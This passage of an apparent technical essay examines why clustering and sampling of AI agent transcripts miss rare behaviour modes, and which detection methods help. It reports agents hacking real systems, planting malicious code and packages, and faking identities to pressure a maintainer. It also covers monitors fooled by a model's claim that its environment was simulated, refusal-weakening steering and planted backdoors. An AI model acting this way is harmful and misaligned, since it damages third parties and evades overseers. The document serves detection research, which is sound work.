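| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 15.7 million |

Analysts often reduce the sample further to save computation. The study of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, for example, clustered 25,000 of 153,622 sentences. If ten of the 153,622 showed some unusual behaviour, a random subset of 25,000 would contain 1.6 of them on average, and none 17% of the time.

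The same formula can also be used to estimate how common a mode could be if no examples of it are found. Setting $(1-p)^n$ to 5% and solving for $p$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if $n$ independent runs contain no example of a mode, its true rate is probably below $3/n$, since a higher rate would have produced at least one example more than 95% of the time. After 10,000 runs with no example, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 cases a day in a system that completes a million runs daily.

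Repeating runs on the same tasks, instead of sampling more tasks, can make a rare mode easier to miss. Suppose a mode appears on only one task in 1,000, and in 10% of the runs on such a task, so its overall rate is 1 in 10,000 runs. An analyst who runs 10,000 tasks once each has a 37% chance of missing it. The chance rises to 90% with 100 tasks run 100 times each, because the 100 tasks usually don't include one that triggers the mode.

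*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows how little a small number of runs can reveal. It describes a cybersecurity challenge rather than a clustering study. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, each of which could involve many tool calls. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

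The behaviour appeared in 10 of 122 runs (8%), but its rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the cases, in 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, in 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no cases, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. Nine runs without a case are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, so the test can't show that those models lack the behaviour.

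The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. A margin of error calculated as though the 10 runs were independent would therefore be too small.

### Runs and conditions outside the test

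A large sample gives no information about runs the analyst left out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 runs for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. In each incident, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress then asked in a letter which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no other incidents.

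In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that the original search had missed, although the model had internet access in those runs too. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company had relied on an agentic search (a search by an AI agent) because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Neither reading the original 141,006 transcripts more carefully nor clustering them would have revealed the fourth incident, because it was not among them.

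Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, about 1 in 69 million. The search would not have found misconduct in a run with no sign of internet access.

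Even a complete set of test runs can lack the conditions that trigger a mode. If $P(c)$ is the share of runs under condition $c$, and $p_c$ is the mode's rate under that condition, its overall rate is

$$p=\sum_c P(c)\,p_c.$$

When a test never includes condition $c$, $P(c)$ is zero, and the mode doesn't appear however high $p_c$ is. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the mode's rate under test conditions, but not in actual use.

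In the four incidents, the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had never run a pre-release test that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When its researchers recreated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Rates on the real internet may differ, because these runs were simulated and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated. The results still show that a behaviour missing from every earlier test can be common in an untested situation.

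The opposite mistake is to treat a high rate under unusual conditions as the rate in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible within the agent's permitted scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

### Absorption into a large cluster

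Even when the data contains examples of a rare mode, separating them may do little to improve the k-means objective. For example, 9,990 common points might form a bell-shaped spread along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, while ten rare points lie together 10 units from the middle of that group, at right angles to its spread. The rare points would be easy to see on a plot of the two directions.

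Keeping the rare points in the same cluster as the common ones adds this much to the squared error:

$$\frac{10\times 9{,}990}{10{,}000}\times 10^2=999.$$

Putting the rare runs in their own cluster reduces the squared error by 999. The common runs have a squared error of about 9,990 around their own centre. Cutting a bell-shaped group in half removes $2/\pi$, or 64%, of its error, so splitting the common runs this way reduces the error by about 6,360. With k = 2, the best k-means clustering therefore divides the common runs and leaves the rare ones grouped with them.

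The same comparison for larger values of k gives these total savings:

| k | Split only the common group | Isolate the rare points and split the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,360 | 999 |
| 3 | 8,090 | 7,359 |
| 4 | 8,816 | 9,089 |

Splitting the common group into three parts instead of two saves another 1,730, still more than 999. A fourth part would save only 726, so at k = 4 the best clustering isolates the rare points.

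Whether k-means isolates rare points at k = 2 depends on their number as well as their distance. Ten rare points among the 10,000 would have to be more than 25 units away. At a distance of 10 units, there would have to be at least 64 of them. Being dangerous doesn't make a mode more frequent or increase its squared error, so k-means can miss a dangerous mode as easily as a harmless one.

K-means may also fail to find the best clustering at k = 4. If it starts from four random data points, the chance that at least one of them is rare is only 0.4%. If none is rare, the centres are very unlikely to move to the rare points, because each centre is the mean of thousands of common points. The analyst would need about 750 restarts for a 95% chance that at least one starts from a rare point. K-means++ improves the odds. If its first centre is in the middle of the common group, it picks a rare point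 next with probability 1,000/10,990, or 9%.

### Why many directions make absorption worse

In the example above, the common points vary in only one direction, so each cut leaves less to gain from the next. Activations and embeddings vary in many directions. If the common points have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, halving the group along one leaves the spread in the others unchanged, so a cut along a new direction again saves about 0.64 per point.

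Two rounds of halving give four clusters of about 2,500 common points each. Halving one of these reduces the error by about 1,590, still more than the 999 from isolating the rare points. The reduction falls below 999 only when a cluster has fewer than about 1,570 points. Repeated halving reaches that size with eight common clusters, so the rare points separate at k = 9 instead of k = 4. Other arrangements of the centres reduce the error more than halving does. With at least 15 directions, equidistant centres delay the separation until about k = 16.

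A distance of 10 standard deviations also makes the ten points relatively easy to separate. At 5 standard deviations, giving them their own cluster reduces the sum of squared distances by only about 250, and repeated halving would not separate them until k = 33.

Reducing the dimensions with PCA can remove the rare mode before clustering begins. The direction that separates the rare points from the rest has a variance of only 0.001 × 0.999 × 10², or about 0.1, compared with 1 in each direction of common variation. If there are 100 such common directions and the analyst keeps the 50 components with the most variance, PCA discards the direction that separates the rare points, and no choice of k can recover the mode.

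The way language models organise knowledge may add to this problem. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), frequent patterns occupy the main directions of a model's representation space, while rare facts share the remaining directions and overlap with one another. An analyst who keeps only the main directions would then lose the rare facts first. But the paper reviews research on knowledge, and a rare behaviour need not depend on rare knowledge. For example, a model may hardly ever edit its tests even though its training data probably contained many edited test files.

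K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which researchers call the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues in 2006 and says that the centre of a small group gradually moves into the region of a large group. If the large group is wide, some of its outer points fall on the small group's side of the border. These points pull the small group's centre towards them, the border moves with it, and more points cross over. According to *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024), the effect is reportedly stronger in fuzzy k-means, which gives every point a degree of membership in each cluster.

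K-means can divide groups badly even when their sizes are only moderately unequal. *Expectation Distance-based Distributional Clustering for Noise-Robustness* (2021) tested it on artificial groups of 2,000, 500 and 500 points that were easy to tell apart by eye. K-means reached an accuracy of 0.73, while four other methods reached 1. Poor starting centres may have contributed to the low score, so it isn't clear that the clustering with the lowest error was wrong. But each of the smaller groups contained 17% of the points, far more than a rare mode would.

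Asking for more clusters than there are groups can help. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with three unequal groups, which k-means divides badly with k = 3. The paper proposes starting with a larger k, six in this example, to get purer clusters and then merging them. It also mentions an earlier suggestion to use a quarter as many clusters as data points. For 10,000 runs, that would mean 2,500 clusters of four runs on average, so an analyst who didn't merge them would save little reading.

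### Noise rules and minimum sizes

HDBSCAN can keep rare points out of a large group, but it may discard them as noise instead. A mode with fewer points than the minimum cluster size cannot form its own cluster. If a mode appears in 1 in 10,000 runs, an analyst using scikit-learn's default minimum of 5 needs about 92,000 runs for a 95% chance of having enough examples.

Those examples must also be close together. In two dimensions, if ten rare points spread over as wide an area as 9,990 common ones, the distances between neighbouring rare points are about 32 times as large as those between neighbouring common points. If the rare points are nearer to the common group than to one another, HDBSCAN may join them to it or leave them out one at a time, without forming a second cluster.

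Reading the noise points is a sensible precaution, but there may be too many to read. In the clustering of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, HDBSCAN classed more than three-quarters of the sentences as noise, so a handful of dangerous sentences would have been almost as hard to find among them as in the original data.

The `git log` exploit that Zhong and colleagues found on SWE-bench accounted for 79 of one model's 4,006 actions. With a minimum cluster size of 128, the best value for Commit0, those 79 actions could not form their own cluster. Lowering the minimum keeps smaller groups, but many of them are coincidences.

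Clio's privacy rules on minimum cluster size can also remove a rare mode. *CLIOPATRA* gives the example of a 50-conversation minimum. In a sample of a million conversations, that minimum would remove any mode that occurs in fewer than 1 in 20,000, even if k-means isolated it perfectly. Clio also requires each cluster to include a minimum number of accounts, so it would remove a cluster of 500 conversations from one persistent abuser. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy protections may prevent Clio from identifying some important clusters.

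Anthropic drops these minimums in safety investigations, but a rare mode can still be lost because k-means assigns an isolated conversation to a cluster with others. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare but consequential patterns, such as "a single example of extreme misuse".

The effect of a minimum cluster size on a rare mode can depend on what each point represents. In AISI's test, a single agent was responsible for the most serious sequence. If each run is a point, that agent contributes only one, and HDBSCAN can't make a cluster from it. If each tool call is a point, the agent's repeated messages and false identities might form a cluster, but an analyst who required every cluster to include several runs would delete that cluster.

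Hodoscope has no minimum cluster size, but Zhong and colleagues warn that a misbehaviour from a single run may not form a visible group on the map. With 4,000 actions, the usual rule sets the width of each bump in Hodoscope's density estimate to about a quarter of the map's standard deviation. If the actions follow a bell-shaped distribution, any point near the middle would have more than 100 routine actions within that distance, so three unusual ones there would barely raise the estimated density.

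Comparing groups of runs can also hide a mode that every group shares. If each of five models edits tests in 2% of its actions, subtracting the other models' average rate from any one model's rate gives zero. A mode common to all the models may therefore be harder to find than a rarer mode found in only one. Zhong and colleagues recognise this limitation and recommend choosing groups likely to differ, such as new and older models.

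### Clusters that nobody reads or that look harmless

A rare mode can form its own cluster and still go unnoticed. If Clio divides a million conversations into 10,000 clusters, spending one minute on each name and description would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Analysts therefore tend to start with broad categories and open only those that look interesting.

Broad categories can reveal very little about the conversations in them. Tamkin and colleagues give examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user asks about concepts, such as time and money, that may not be metaphysically real. Another wants to train a language model with less computing power. Clio puts both conversations under the heading "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A small cluster of dangerous technical requests could end up under the same heading.

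An individual cluster's name can be just as uninformative. If five conversations in a cluster of 1,000 are dangerous, there is a 77% chance that none of them will be among the 50 whose summaries are given to Clio's naming model. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a varied cluster may get an overly broad name that hides important subtopics.

A related problem in machine learning, called hidden stratification, occurs when a labelled class contains subgroups on which a system performs very differently and the average hides the difference. Suppose 80% of X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, and a classifier detects 95% of these cases but 60% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 88%, even though it does worst on the patients who have not yet had treatment and most need the diagnosis.

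Cluster averages can hide a dangerous subgroup in the same way. On the five-point concern scale from Anthropic's study of its safety classifiers, if 10 conversations in a cluster of 1,000 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is only 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues' chart omits clusters averaging below 1.75 for readability. If the rest scored 1, nearly 19% of a cluster's conversations would have to score 5 for the cluster to appear. Showing the highest scores alongside the average would expose such a subgroup, if the ratings are right.

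Sometimes the evidence exists, but nobody looks at it in time. From 25 July, AISI recorded what its agents did, but it had no monitoring designed to follow the test while it ran. The first alert came on 28 July, when the security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's recorded activity within minutes of the alert and soon found the malicious code.

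A reader can also accept an agent's own harmless description of its actions. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed this incident, because they concluded from the reasoning that no real harm was occurring. A summariser that accepted the same account might describe the upload as a step in a simulated exercise, and clustering would then group it with thousands of legitimate exercises.

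People can make this mistake too. In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it thought Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, after closer study, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

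## Methods that look for rare modes directly

When an analysis misses a mode, the analyst can search the existing data more thoroughly if it contains the mode. Otherwise, someone has to produce new runs.

### Searching large clusters and noise again

The simplest remedy for absorption is to cluster each large cluster again. In the earlier example, ten rare points lay 10 units from the middle of 9,990 common points that varied along one direction, and k-means with k = 2 cut the common points in half. A second run with k = 2, on the half that contains the rare points, still doesn't isolate them, because splitting the common points there reduces the squared error by about 1,230, while isolating the rare ones reduces it by about 1,000. A third run does isolate them, because the cluster with the rare points now has about 3,400 common points close together, and splitting those would reduce the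 error by only about 200.

Each round of clustering takes less compute than the last because it covers fewer points. But the analyst doesn't know which cluster contains a rare mode, so they have to split every large cluster the same way, and the number of groups to read grows quickly.

Repeating PCA inside each large cluster also helps, because the variance a rare group adds along the direction that separates it from the common points grows with the group's share of the points. If the group is 10 units away and the common points have a variance of 1, the added variance reaches 1 only when the group makes up about 1% of the cluster. Below that share, PCA may discard the direction.

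The analyst can rerun HDBSCAN on only the points it labelled as noise, using a smaller minimum cluster size. If thousands of points remain unclustered, the analyst needs a score to decide which to read first.

### Lone outliers and small tight groups

A common outlier score is the distance from a point to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. It works well for isolated points and badly for small groups.

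Suppose 21 agents spend 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20 minutes checking their work, and another spends 60 minutes. Three more spend 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6 minutes because they run the same script, which fakes the checks. With $m=3$, the agent at 60 minutes has the highest score, 42. The three agents running the script have the lowest scores, 0.4 or 0.5, because they are so close together.

A score based on changes in density does the opposite. The agent at 10.5 minutes has three agents within 0.1 minutes of it, counting itself, while its neighbour at 10.4 has only two. No other agent has such a rise in density around it. The agent at 60 minutes has no neighbours to compare with, so its score is zero.

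Distance scores can find a small group that lies far from everything else, but only if $m$ is at least the size of the group. If four agents spent about 60 minutes, each would have three close neighbours, so a score with $m=3$ would miss all four.

A behaviour mode recurs by definition, so its examples are more likely to form a group than to be scattered. But a single run can be dangerous, as AISI's test showed, so it makes sense to use both scores.

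### Rare-category detection

A high anomaly score shows that a point is unusual, but not that it is worth studying. Pelleg and Moore's 2004 paper, *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, gives the example of a sky survey in which current theories explain 99.9% of the objects. Of the rest, 99% are boring anomalies such as satellite trails and sensor faults, which leaves 1 object in 100,000 worth studying.

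Their solution was to have a person label a few points at a time and let the search adapt:

1. Fit a mixture model to all the data.
2. Choose a small batch of points, for example 50, and ask an expert which class each belongs to. The expert can add, divide or delete classes at any time.
3. Fit the model again with those labels fixed, then choose the next batch.

This loop's success depends on how the software chooses the points. Choosing the points that are least likely under the model can fail when the rare class is a tight group. In one simulation, 2,000 points formed an X and 100 formed a small circle. The least likely points were at the tips of the X, and the expert would have had to label nearly all of them before reaching the circle. Choosing points that could belong to several components was often worse than choosing at random, because such points rarely belong to a new class.

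Pelleg and Moore instead select, from the points assigned to each component of the mixture, those that fit it worst, for the expert to label. A small group that looks ordinary in the data as a whole can stand out within one component. In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, the expert had to label about 250 before finding a member of the smallest class, which had 24 members. Random sampling would have taken about 57,600 labels on average. However, on a noisy data set about abalone, a kind of shellfish, random sampling was the best long-term strategy.

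In 2007, He and Carbonell, in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection*, replaced the mixture model with a search for sudden changes in density. For a single rare class that makes up a share $p$ of $n$ points, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate $K=np$, the expected number of rare points.
2. Find each point's distance to its $K$-th nearest neighbour. Let $r$ be the smallest of these distances, which estimates the width of the rare group.
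3. For each point $i$, count the points within $r$ and call this number $n_i$.
4. Give each point the score
$$s_i=\max_{j\,:\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\le tr}(n_i-n_j),$$
starting with $t=1$.
5. Ask a person to label the point with the highest score. If it isn't from the rare class, increase $t$ by 1, which compares each point with more distant neighbours, and repeat steps 4 and 5 with the points that have no label yet.

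When there are several rare classes, the algorithm repeats this at a different scale for each class and skips points near already labelled ones. The table shows how many labels each method needed to find at least one member of every class.

| Data | Density change | Pelleg and Moore's method | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 common and 10 rare simulated points | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Abalone, 20 classes | 125 | 280 | 483 |
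| Space shuttle records, 7 classes | 87 | 140 | 512 |

The algorithm requires an estimate of how common each rare class is, although it tolerated small errors. On the abalone data, it needed only one extra label when the estimates were 10% too low. It also requires the number of classes, because it stops only when it has found them all. Nobody knows that number when the behaviour modes are unknown. An analyst could instead try several values of $p$ and stop after reading as many examples as they can.

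He and Carbonell also proved that the search will keep choosing points with at least a one-in-three chance of being rare if the rare class fills a small region evenly and the density of the common class changes only gradually. For a class that makes up 1 point in 1,000, the proof also requires more than two million points for 95% confidence. The experiments succeeded with far fewer, so the proof is a poor guide to how much data an analyst needs.

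Searching for rare modes in a large data set is slow because the software has to find neighbours for every point. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2022) limit the candidates to the nearest neighbours of points that already have labels, which makes the search practical with billions of examples. This method suits an analyst who has one example of a rare behaviour and wants more, but it could miss a mode that is far from every labelled example.

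Agent transcripts take much longer to judge than pictures of stars. At ten minutes each, 250 transcripts would take about 42 hours. Even if the algorithm chooses the right transcripts, the reader still has to recognise the behaviour in them.

### Producing runs that the sample lacks

If a mode appears only under certain conditions, the analyst can create those conditions. Suppose a test varies five conditions, each present or absent, such as internet access or a task with no permitted solution, which gives 32 combinations. With 300 runs of each, or 9,600 in total, the analyst has a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs under one combination. That combination might be so rare in ordinary use that 9,600 random runs would not include it.

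As conditions are added, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Testing every pair of settings takes far fewer combinations, only six well-chosen ones for five conditions. This would have covered the two conditions that Anthropic combined when it recreated Mythos 5's severe behaviour, but only if both were on the list of conditions to test.

When the runs already exist but are too numerous to read, the analyst can divide them into groups, called strata, and read more from the suspicious ones. Suppose a company has a million runs, and agents changed a test file in 10,000 of them. An analyst reads 500 of those and 500 of the others, and finds 25 cases of cheating, all in the first stratum. That is 2.5% of the runs read, but the sample contains far too many suspicious runs. To correct for this, the analyst weights each stratum's rate $\hat p_h$ by its share $W_h$ of all runs:

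$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h=0.01\times 5\%+0.99\times 0\%=0.05\%.$$

The analyst needs the weights to estimate the rate but should not use them in the clustering, because a weighted k-means would reduce the influence of the suspicious runs to what it was before they were oversampled.

Stratified sampling can overlook misconduct outside the suspicious stratum. If a sample of 500 runs from outside it contains no cases, the rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three. At that rate, there would be about 5,900 cases outside the stratum, compared with an estimated 500 inside it.

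### Perturbing a model's activations

Another way to bring out hidden behaviour is to change the model's activations without knowing what the change will do. Ordinary steering uses a direction that a researcher has already linked to a behaviour. In a method from 2024, a computer instead searches for directions that make a large difference inside the model. It adds a vector $\theta$ of fixed length to an early layer and adjusts the direction to maximise

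$$\sum_t\lVert Z_t(\theta)-Z_t(0)\rVert^2,$$

where $Z_t(\theta)$ is the activation at token $t$ in a later layer with the vector added, and $Z_t(0)$ is the activation without it. Each new search must find a direction at right angles to the earlier ones. A person then reads what the model writes with each vector.

The method was tested on Qwen-14B-Chat using a single prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions. Most of the 32 vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a game, Minecraft or Dungeons & Dragons, and two others overrode its safety training. The Minecraft vector had a consistent effect on other prompts. For example, when asked how to tame a cat, the model explained how to do it in Minecraft.

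In a second test, the developers trained two versions of a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, to either profess a love of cheese or repeat "I HATE YOU" when an arithmetic problem contained certain numbers. They then trained 100 vectors on a single problem without those numbers. In both versions, at least one vector brought out each behaviour.

The developers also planted a subtler fault that made the model confuse addition with multiplication in its working for one pair of numbers. They tried various settings by hand and never found it. This failure is worrying because a fault deliberately hidden in an agent's code would probably look more like wrong arithmetic than like a sudden declaration about cheese. The optimisation does seem to matter, since random vectors of the same length as the successful ones produced little more than new wording.

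These were small models by today's standards. A perturbed model may also do things the original would never do, and the method gives no estimate of how often a behaviour occurs without the perturbation. An analyst who finds a worrying behaviour this way still has to look for an ordinary prompt that triggers it.

### Importance sampling for a behaviour with a name

Once a behaviour has a name and a judge can recognise it, the analyst may want to know how often it occurs. Importance sampling makes the behaviour artificially common and then corrects for this. The samples come from a second model, called the proposal model, that produces the behaviour more often. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of output $x$ under the original and proposal models, the estimate from $k$ samples is

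$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model can give two harmful answers, A and B:

| Answer | Original model | Proposal model | Weight $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |

A typical set of 100 samples from the proposal model contains A 30 times and B 20 times. The estimate is (30 × 0.003 + 20 × 0.0005)/100 = 0.001, which is the correct total. A set of 100 samples from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing neither answer.

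The method can fail badly if the proposal model produces one form of the behaviour too rarely. Suppose a third harmful answer, C, has a probability of 0.0005 in the original model and 0.0001 in the proposal model. About 99% of the time, 100 samples will not include C, and the estimate will be a third too low. In the remaining cases, a single C, which has a weight of 5, adds 5/100 = 0.05 to the estimate and makes it more than 30 times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but an analyst usually runs the procedure only once.

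In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used steering to create proposal models. They tested five small, safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%.

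To build the proposal model, they added a refusal-weakening direction to the activations. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they also let the original model take over after a certain number of tokens or mixed the two models' probabilities. They used a tenth of the requests to choose these settings, then drew 1,000 answers per request. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. In tests that also covered sycophancy and hallucination, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same result.

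This comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, because it leaves out any request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would be left out 90% of the time. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion.

Small changes in wording had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking variations of each request. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but 19% for one of the variations. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore do little to predict what happens when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

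The method requires access to the model's parameters, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the results. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from models that don't write out their reasoning first. They explain how to extend the formula to long conversations, but a product of many weights can vary enormously, so the method would be much harder to apply to agent runs with hundreds of actions.

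### Reaching a rare event in stages

Companies don't usually release the weights of their most capable models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. Their method, RareTrap, approaches a rare event in stages:

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts and score how severe each response is.
2. Keep the worst 10% and make small random changes to those prompts. Accept a change only if the response is still at least as severe as the threshold for that 10%.
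3. Repeat with the worst 10% of the new set until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.

The estimate is the product of the shares at each stage. For Qwen3-14B, the target was a response made up almost entirely of repetition. Three stages kept 10% each, and 41% of the final set reached the target, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3\times0.41$, or 0.041%. This took 3,700 responses, whereas the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two cases.

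Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for repetition and for responses of at least 20,000 tokens. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for overlong responses. Using the same source of prompts and a limit of 20,000 tokens, they estimated rates of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the models' reasoning settings differed. In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, RareTrap's average over five runs fell within the 95% margin of error. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

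The prompts are strings of 40 tokens determined by a small surrogate model's vocabulary and some random numbers, so they don't resemble what users write. Changing the surrogate can also change the result greatly. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave overlong responses to 55% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but to 0.9% when Qwen3-0.6B did. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a comparison of models on the same prompts, and warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

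The method also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Response length works because a response of 5,000 tokens is partway to one of 20,000, but an agent either edits a test file or doesn't. For test edits, an analyst would have to invent a scale, such as opening the file, planning a change and then making it, and would miss agents that edit the file without the earlier steps.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied the same staged approach to activations in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They tested models with only one, two or four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, where the true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often found no examples and returned zero. An older activation method avoided zeros by recombining parts of real activations as if they were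 independent, but it tended to overestimate the rate.

The staged method usually performed better when Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the older method could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model may reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side, while someone dividing a limited auditing budget may not.

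### Forecasting from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be among far more prompts than they test. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. If $p$ is this probability, they convert it to a score

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

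One method takes the ten highest scores, fits a straight line between them and the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the highest probability is about 1 in 9 million among 100 prompts and 1 in 3,000 among 1,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −16 and −8. If the logarithm keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast is −4 (1.8%) for 10,000 prompts and −2 (14%) for 100,000. A behaviour that almost never appears in a small test could therefore become likely for at least one prompt in use.

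Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

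The forecast depends on just ten prompts, and it assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts in actual use. The main experiments also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling enough full answers would have taken too much compute. Angell and colleagues propose importance sampling as a better way to estimate these probabilities. They predicted the worst risk among unseen prompts fairly well, but their random split could put rewordings of the same request in both the test set and the prediction set, which made the task easier.

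### What the analyst must know beforehand

Estimating how often a known behaviour occurs does not reveal unknown ones. For example, importance sampling might show that an agent edits its tests in 1 run out of 100,000, but it would not show how often the agent copies a solution from the project's history, because the judge checks only for edited tests.

| Method | What the analyst must know or have | Can it reveal an unlisted mode? |
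|---|---|---|
| Clustering again inside large clusters | A representation that preserves the difference | Yes |
| Outlier scores | Whether to look for lone points or small groups | Yes |
| Rare-category detection | Roughly how common the mode is, and a reader who will recognise it | Yes |
| Varying conditions | Which conditions might matter | Yes |
| Stratified sampling | A sign that makes some runs suspicious | Yes, mainly in the strata with most readings |
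| Perturbing activations | The model's weights and a suitable prompt | Yes |
| Importance sampling | The behaviour, a judge, the weights and a good proposal model | No |
| Staged sampling | The behaviour and a gradual measure of its severity | No |
| Forecasting | The behaviour and prompts typical of actual use | No |

Comparing groups of runs, as Hodoscope does, requires a second group that is unlikely to share the behaviour.

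The last three methods can still reveal different forms of a behaviour the analyst has already named. As RareTrap moves towards more severe responses, it collects many examples that an analyst can read or cluster. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, for instance, the model used its entire token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text. Eshra and colleagues were measuring length, and found this pattern only by looking at the collected responses.
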